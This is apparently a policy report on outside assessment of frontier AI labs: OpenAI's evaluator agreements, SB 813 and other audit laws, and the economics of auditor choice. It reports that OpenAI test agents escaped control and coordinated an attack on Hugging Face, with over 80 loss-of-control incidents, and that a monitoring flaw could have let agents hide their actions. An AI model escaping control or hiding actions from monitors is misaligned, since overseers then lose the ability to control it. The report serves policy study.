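| Access | Selected models, code, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
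| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Choice of staff and material | OpenAI selects staff, though Apollo can suggest names | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access | OpenAI approves both in advance | Not reported |
| What OpenAI may withhold | Material that is technically infeasible to supply, a security risk or intellectual property | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
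| Publication | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details | Not reported | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

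Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an external verdict. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor that works mainly for the developer's own researchers gives the public less to rely on than one that publishes a judgement.

### What assessors may hear and publish

Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI can withhold or redact material for the reasons in the table, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers then have to take Apollo's word for it.

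The rules on interviews are stricter. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

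The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. Suppose that five of the 100 people who work on a system know about a serious fault and would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 100 at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. This does not require bad intentions, because the company might simply pick the people who know its official procedures best. (The figures are invented.)

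Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that assessors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other researchers, ostensibly over information shared in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors, even if they were justified.

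OpenAI replied that embedded assessments do not yet have settled standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Access has improved in some respects. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a programming interface, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received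 a 61-page report, the public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo has the right to explain redactions, which is a clear improvement.

The remaining restrictions have a legitimate purpose. Developers worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. A Financial Express columnist accepts both reasons for confidentiality but distinguishes them from protecting a company from embarrassment. He argues that the developer should be able to correct errors and flag security risks, while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusion. Apollo's rules on redactions are fairly close to this.

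Secrecy is a weaker defence of the limits on interviews and Slack, because Anthropic has similar secrets and has accepted more openness. In October, it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and gave up the right to approve their reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can also examine Anthropic's safety practices, but none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out.

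### What the White House Accord leaves open

OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks they find, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response.

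According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore claim to have met the same commitment after assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who can provide them, but OpenAI's agreements support her point. OpenAI announced both Apollo's and Goodfire's work as independent assessments, but Apollo will publish two reports on specific claims about OpenAI's models, while Goodfire will mostly help the company's researchers.

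The gap also makes it easier to substitute the accord for Altman's more demanding promise of employee-like access. OpenAI may well be meeting the accord, because outsiders will examine some of its safety controls, but that does not mean it has kept Altman's promise. thezvi notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the agreements but did not mention the promise.

### California's lawsuit

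In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give investigators details of the incidents.

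California is suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices. It wants an injunction and civil penalties. The allegations have not yet been tested in court. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

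The August investigation supports the state's description of a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents, and it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that no human directed them. But the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so neither side can fairly cite them on whether the company took reasonable care. They also cannot settle whether OpenAI missed warnings in May or June, because almost all their data came from a single week in July.

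ITPro reports that when OpenAI announced the November agreements, it listed the investigation as part of its "years of work with third party evaluators". The investigation is a fair example of giving outsiders access after a serious failure, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was right to run the tests.

Even a much broader investigation would struggle to judge that decision from the breach alone. Suppose OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission in 40 tests, and four of those tests had ended in a break-in. Someone who investigated only the four break-ins would find an earlier warning every time, so each break-in would look easy to foresee. But a manager who saw the warning beforehand would have faced a one in ten chance of a break-in, which might still justify stopping the test, given the possible harm. To calculate that chance, an investigator would also need the records of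 the 36 tests in which nothing further happened.

The 80 or more incidents in California's complaint could supply some of the missing cases, but only if combined with records of similar tests that went well. An investigator would also need to know who saw each warning, what they believed at the time and what OpenAI would have lost by stopping. OpenAI's emails and internal messages may show this better than its agents' transcripts, and the state can try to obtain those messages through the court.

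Assessors inside a company can examine its controls before an accident. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Nobody can verify that, but the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring gives it some support, because the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood have not verified this.

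Finding such flaws is different from judging whether managers acted properly on what they knew. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to answering that question, because OpenAI says it will share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

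## California's SB 813 and the legal weight of a certificate

The court hearing California's lawsuit against OpenAI can decide how much weight to give outside assessors' findings. In 2025 the state's legislature considered a bill, SB 813, that would have taken much of that decision away from courts in injury cases. People injured by an AI product that a private assessor had certified would have had almost no chance of compensation. Legislators removed this provision before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and under the new law an audit is only evidence.

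### How the protection disappeared

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, meaning it would defeat a claim even if the defendant was careless. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

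The bill's liability shield covered companies that used a certified product as well as its developer, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable.

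McNerney then agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care, unless the claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to that presumption (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill stalled in that committee on 23 May (Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025).

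McNerney had dropped the presumption by the time the bill moved again in January 2026. The new version would have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis from July, describes the amendments that added the rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an injury claim. Legislators later dropped the commission too and gave its work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

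### The law that Newsom signed

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply to become an IVO, what criteria it must meet, and when the agency can suspend an IVO or end its designation. The bill's full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

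An IVO has a broad remit, covering "the risks posed by an AI system or model". The law does not list those risks, set a pass mark or provide for certificates. It also does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

The agency must consider whether an IVO is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from such a company, but not one that depends on the result. It must not rely on the company for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

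No special protection from liability survived in the law. It gives a developer no defence or presumption for meeting a standard, and it creates no liability merely for failing to meet one. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant to an injury claim if the audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter". This wording does not mention the audit's result, although a court would surely want to know it. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but nothing expressly requires it to publish a list of standards that audits should follow, so a court may have to decide which standards count.

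Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day, CIO Dive reported. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. They must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but do not have to measure how often an unsafe system would pass.

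AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking such a job for a further 12 months. Registered accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

### One injury claim under three rules

Suppose a delivery van running certified driving software hits a cyclist at dusk in May, causing her $500,000 in losses. The certifier finished its assessment in January. In March, an engineer warned managers by email that the software sometimes failed to detect cyclists in low light, but the managers postponed the repair until June. The cyclist sues the developer for negligence. Under ordinary California law, she must prove that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused her injuries.

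| Effect of the certificate or audit | What the developer must prove | What the cyclist must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | The certificate was valid in May | Intentional misconduct | She loses |
| Rebuttable presumption | The certificate was valid in May | Contrary evidence first, then carelessness and causation | She can win with the email |
| Evidence only | Nothing, but it can offer the audit in its favour | Carelessness and causation | She can win if the jury finds the email more persuasive than the audit |

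Under the complete defence, the email would hardly matter, because the managers' decision to delay the repair when they knew of a danger was careless but probably not intentional misconduct. It also would not matter if the certifier had never tested the software at dusk, because the defence depended on whether the certificate was valid on the day of the injury, not on what the certifier had examined.

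The presumption would have changed much less than its name suggests. Once the court accepted the email as contrary evidence, the cyclist would have had to prove carelessness, just as she would have without the presumption. The presumption would have helped the developer more if she had no email and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, which California courts allow for some accidents that do not normally happen without negligence. A court might then have held that the certificate cancelled the inference.

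If the audit is only evidence, the jury can consider it alongside the email. The developer could argue that inviting outside auditors shows it was careful. The cyclist could reply that the auditors finished two months before the engineer's warning. If they never tested at dusk, their verdict is not evidence about this fault. It may still be evidence that the developer was careful in general, but that would not excuse the delay in March.

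The cyclist might also claim that the software was a defective product. In California, someone injured by a defective product can win without proving that its maker was careless, although it is not settled when software counts as a product. The complete defence would have blocked this claim, but the presumption should not have affected it, because the developer's care would not have been at issue.

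The three rules also give the developer different reasons to repair the fault in March. Suppose an immediate repair would cost $2 million, and waiting until June would mean ten injuries of $500,000 each. If each injured person has an 80% chance of winning in court without a certificate, the developer expects to pay $4 million for waiting, so the repair is cheaper. It remains cheaper as long as their chance of winning is above 40% ($2 million ÷ $5 million). A certificate that reduced the chance from 80% to 60% would therefore leave the developer's decision unchanged. Under a complete defence the chance is close to zero, and the developer saves $2 million by leaving in place a fault that costs other people $5 million. (These figures are invented.)

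A strict certifier could restore the incentive by withdrawing the certificate of any developer that ignored a known fault. The 2025 bill required certifiers to plan for the disclosure of newly detected risks by developers, and to say when an updated product needed a new certificate. But this would have worked only if the developer reported the email and the certifier acted before the accident.

### What American courts do with medical devices

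American courts have already ruled on when a regulator's favourable verdict blocks an injury claim. Federal law bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. An award of damages can count as such a requirement because it effectively obliges the manufacturer to change the device.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA might never have examined the older device's safety and had not required the manufacturer to use any particular design.

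The court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery, but the FDA had given this catheter premarket approval after examining evidence that the device itself was safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer generally cannot make changes that affect safety without the agency's permission. The court held that premarket approval did impose federal requirements, so Riegel could not claim that state law required a safer design. In *Lohr*, the court had noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review, compared with 20 hours on clearance by similarity.

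The two reviews have different legal effects because the FDA answered a different question in each. In *Riegel*, the court held that Congress had given the FDA the final say on the catheter's design, without finding that the catheter was safe. The FDA's approval blocked the claim because it gave permission for the design, regardless of its value as evidence of safety.

The original SB 813 would have given developers stronger protection than *Riegel* gave manufacturers, based on a weaker review. Private bodies, rather than a public regulator, would have examined the products, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans for doing so. *Riegel* left patients free to sue if a manufacturer had broken the FDA's requirements, but SB 813's complete defence would have protected a developer that had broken its certifier's rules until the certifier withdrew the certificate. A coalition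 including the Children's Advocacy Institute made this objection in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act also contains a presumption, but it concerns compliance with the Act, not whether a developer must compensate someone. European standards bodies write technical documents called harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a high-risk AI system that meets it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the Act's corresponding requirements.

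The presumption applies only "to the extent" that the standard covers those requirements. If a standard covered record-keeping but not accuracy, meeting it would not show whether the system was accurate enough. National authorities can also order a company to deal with a dangerous system even if the system complies with the Act.

This presumption doesn't always depend on an external verdict. Developers of most types of high-risk system check their own compliance. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can also choose to do this if they have applied the harmonised standards, but otherwise they need an outside body to check.

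The EU's revised Product Liability Directive creates a presumption that helps the injured person in compensation claims. If a product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

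### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois, unlike California, made audits compulsory for the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

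Each year, an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess its internal controls. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

A developer that breaks the Illinois act faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so an injured person cannot sue under it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's safety framework, with a good-faith exception. That could make exaggerating a favourable audit riskier for a developer.

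The act does not appear to make a clean audit a defence or to create a presumption of reasonable care. Either side in an ordinary negligence case could presumably still offer the audit as evidence, but its value would depend on what the auditor had examined. A finding that the developer followed its published procedures does not show that the procedures were good enough to prevent the injury.

Federal rules could eventually replace Illinois's audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois act requires state officials to identify federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and complying with those can satisfy the state's. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year.

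### Should a certificate protect the developer?

Supporters of the 2025 bill wanted to give developers a reason to invite scrutiny they could otherwise avoid, and to make developers' duties more predictable. Under negligence law, a company may not learn what a jury considers reasonable until after an accident, whereas a certifier could tell it beforehand. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for managing risks through voluntary cooperation but urged caution about who would do the certifying. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a traditional agency.

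The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, replied that a developer could already tell a jury it had followed good standards. They argued that injured people should not lose their rights because the standards were poor. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the duties would be predictable, because the bill left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined. The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade association, both opposed the 2025 bill although it would have protected many AI companies, which makes it hard to dismiss the proposal as simply serving the industry's interests.

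The Judiciary Committee's staff worried most about incentives. They argued that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new dangers, and that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. More legal protection makes these incentives worse. A certificate that defeats every negligence claim is worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one, and the careless developer has more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

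As a safeguard against lenient certification, the attorney general could remove a certifier that strayed from its plan or whose certified product caused significant harm. McNerney also agreed to add rules on conflicts of interest. But removal was the only penalty for a certifier, and it might come only after someone had been hurt. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, itself included, were likely to qualify. Having so few certifiers might have limited competition among them to be lenient, but it also gave the bill's sponsor a stake in the scheme.

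The final law avoids these dangers but gives developers less reason to hire an IVO. A favourable assessment might reassure customers, insurers and government buyers, but an unfavourable one might help an injured person prove that the developer knew about a fault, and SB 813 does not keep such a report out of court. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a developer to avoid an assessment or to ask for a narrow one. Illinois deals with this problem by making the audit compulsory, although a developer there can still choose an undemanding auditor.

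Legislators could also offer a presumption that covers only the version and dangers the auditor tested, and that ends if the developer later learns of a fault and fails to act. It could protect a developer that had passed a demanding test in low light and had received no sign of trouble since, but it would not protect the van software's developer, whose managers ignored a warning. However, lawyers would argue about the audit's scope in almost every case, so developers would lose some of the predictability that supporters wanted.

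## How the choice of assessor, question and payment shapes the verdict

Illinois developers must have an audit, but they can choose the auditor. Choices like this can produce a favourable verdict on an unsafe system even if every assessor is honest and nobody misreports a result. A developer may pick an easy test, or hire several assessors and publish only the most favourable report. An assessor who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, and an experiment on factory pollution found that this effect can be large.

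### Choosing the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether someone can gain by choosing what evidence to gather, even if they must by law report everything they find and their audience knows their motive. Their example is a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run and then presents the results to a judge. The same arithmetic applies to a developer and a regulator.

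Suppose 30% of AI systems are safe, and a regulator approves any system it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. Both sides know these figures, but neither knows whether a particular system is safe. Without a test, the regulator refuses every system. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% that are safe.

The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe system and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, all 300 safe ones pass, and so do 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. Half of the systems that pass are unsafe, but a 50% chance of being safe is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves all 600, or 60% of the total.

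The regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it, so nobody has deceived it. But only the developer has gained from the test. By refusing every system, the regulator would have made the right decision about 700 of the 1,000. With the test, it still makes 700 right decisions, correctly approving 300 systems and correctly refusing 400.

The figure of three in seven comes from making the chance of safety after a pass equal to the regulator's threshold. If *s* is the share of systems that are safe, *t* the threshold and *b* the pass rate of unsafe systems, then:

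s ÷ [s + b(1 − s)] = t

b = s(1 − t) ÷ [t(1 − s)]

A higher threshold forces the developer to choose a harder test:

| Confidence the regulator requires | Unsafe systems the developer's best test lets through | Systems approved out of 1,000 | Unsafe systems among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 600 | 300 |
| 75% | 14% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 4.8% | 333 | 33 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 303 | 3 |

The regulator approves all 300 safe systems in every row, so it loses nothing by announcing a strict threshold in advance and keeping to it. This assumes that a harder test exists and that developers can afford it. Such a test often doesn't exist for rare harms, and a 99% threshold might then keep safe systems off the market too.

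The developer gains from testing only if the regulator would otherwise refuse. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor facing a judge who would convict anyway has nothing to gain from an investigation. Similarly, a developer that needs no approval and whose customers already trust it has little commercial reason to commission a test that might change their minds.

You can't tell from an approval rate how good the tests were. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a court that convicts 40% of defendants. That rate could result from prosecutors designing every investigation to win as many convictions as possible, in which case only half of those convicted would be guilty, or from perfect investigations, in which case all of them would be.

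The model is of a deliberate strategy, and there is no evidence that anyone in the eight cases followed one. But an assessor can also set a lenient test by accident, through lack of time or a badly worded question, and the effect on the evidence is the same. Anthropic's staff survey had a single box for all probabilities below 50%. The National Physical Laboratory's definition of an equitable system made it easier for a system to pass a small study than a large one. In both cases, a reader needs to know the verdict's likelihood ratio, even if the people who gave the verdict were honest.

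### Choosing among several assessors

A developer can also get a favourable verdict by asking more than once. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one assessment. If the developer hires five assessors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The developer can then publish the favourable report, which may be accurate in every detail. How much it should reassure a reader depends on what happened to the other four. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe to begin with, and that a safe system has a 95% chance of passing each assessment:

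| What the reader knows | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer hired one assessor, which passed it | 2.3% |
| The developer hired five, and at least one passed it | 7% |
| The developer hired five, and only one passed it | Over 99.9% |
| The developer hired five, and all of them passed it | About 0.005% |

The same published report could belong to any of these rows, so the developer should have to disclose how many assessments it commissioned and what each one found, including any it cancelled halfway. The last row shows that this rule needn't discourage a careful developer from seeking several opinions, since five disclosed passes are far better evidence than one.

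Medicine has a rule of this kind. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Their model also shows why registration helps. If a regulator knows that a developer ran a test, the developer gains nothing by hiding the result, because the regulator will take silence as a bad sign. But the regulator can't draw that conclusion about a test it has never heard of.

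AI has no such register. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. They want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. None of the eight cases shows a developer hiring several assessors and withholding the unfavourable reports, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if one had.

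The 67% figure is probably too high for real assessors, because many use similar methods and would miss the same faults. If all five always agreed, the chance of at least one pass would fall to 20%. But a developer may not need to pay for five assessments. If it knows from experience that one assessor passes 60% of unsafe systems and the others pass far fewer, it can go straight to the lenient one. A register would show only a single assessment, so disclosure would not prevent this.

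### Paying the assessor

The best causal evidence on how payment affects verdicts comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure emissions. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor.

The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a certification renewed every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting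 Firms*, inferred that auditors often did not take all the required readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
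- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points.

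About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's reports were more accurate under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. These auditors were already certified, so a licensing scheme that checks only auditors' qualifications would probably have missed the problem.

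The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even if their readings were checked.

That argument is relevant to California's SB 813, which forbids fees that depend on the result but lets a developer choose its auditor. An auditor who gives an unwelcome verdict still receives the agreed fee but may lose next year's contract.

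### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. For AI, the repeated readings would be the hardest part to copy. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days apart and expect similar numbers, but two assessors of an AI model may disagree without either being careless, because they imagined different attackers or gave the model different tools. Someone could still repeat the more mechanical parts of an assessment, such as scoring a sample of transcripts, but a second reading cannot establish whether an assessor was right about a catastrophe that has a 0.3% chance of happening.

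Random assignment needs a large pool of assessors who can do the same job. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working at the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised bodies that assess frontier AI. These bodies have different skills, so a random draw could send a group that studies deception to judge a model's knowledge of viruses.

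Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, so a more accurate report had consequences. Most frontier AI assessments are voluntary, so a developer that was assigned a strict assessor could decline to take part, unless a law like Illinois's required the assessment.

Payment may be a smaller problem in AI than in Gujarat, at least for now. METR accepts no money from AI companies, and AISI is publicly funded, so paying them through a central fund would change nothing. But both need access to models, and developers control that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A legal right of access might remove that pressure, but a central fund would not.

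Payment will matter more if commercial auditors enter the market, as the new state laws encourage. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors competing for developers' contracts could approve systems without proper scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers or regulators could pay instead, or that a levy on the industry could fund audits. An insurer that covers a developer's losses would want an accurate estimate of the risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work beyond a few studies, including the Gujarat experiment.

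### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has tested a simpler approach. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires independent audits of software that scores or selects job applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers must have had the tool audited for bias within a year of using it, publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

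The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If an employer's software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a lower one and keep using the software.

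*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 of them (5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough to require an audit, so the same product can require one at one company but not at another. Some employers may not have used such software, and others may have commissioned an audit but decided it was safer not to publish it.

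Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring software in general. Suppose 200 employers each commissioned an audit, and half the audits were unfavourable. If employers published all 100 favourable audits and only five of the unfavourable ones, about 95% of the published audits would be favourable.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law and found 116 by November 2024. Some employers and auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. One audit report disappeared before the researchers had finished checking their data. As far as they knew, the city kept no public collection of audits, so a reader who sees one good audit can't tell how many came before it.

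They also found that the published ratios often left out applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. These omissions can change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.9. If another 40 women had left the question blank, and only 10 of them had advanced, the true ratio would be about 0.79. (The figures are invented.)

For software that scores applicants, the audit must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Among 500 men and 500 women, half of each group could score above the median while the top 50 included 40 men and 10 women. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1, although women were a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

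Here the city's rules set the undemanding question, not the employer or its auditor. Companies can also influence a question when the rules are being written. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of hiring software and its omission of age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors, or standards bodies, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

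In a December 2025 report, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

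In the comptroller's review, as in the repeated readings in Gujarat, a second examiner looked at the same material. But the 17 were only potential violations, and nobody has established how many were real. Some of the 17 concerned whether the auditor was independent, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consultancy that offers these audits, so they would gain from stricter enforcement.

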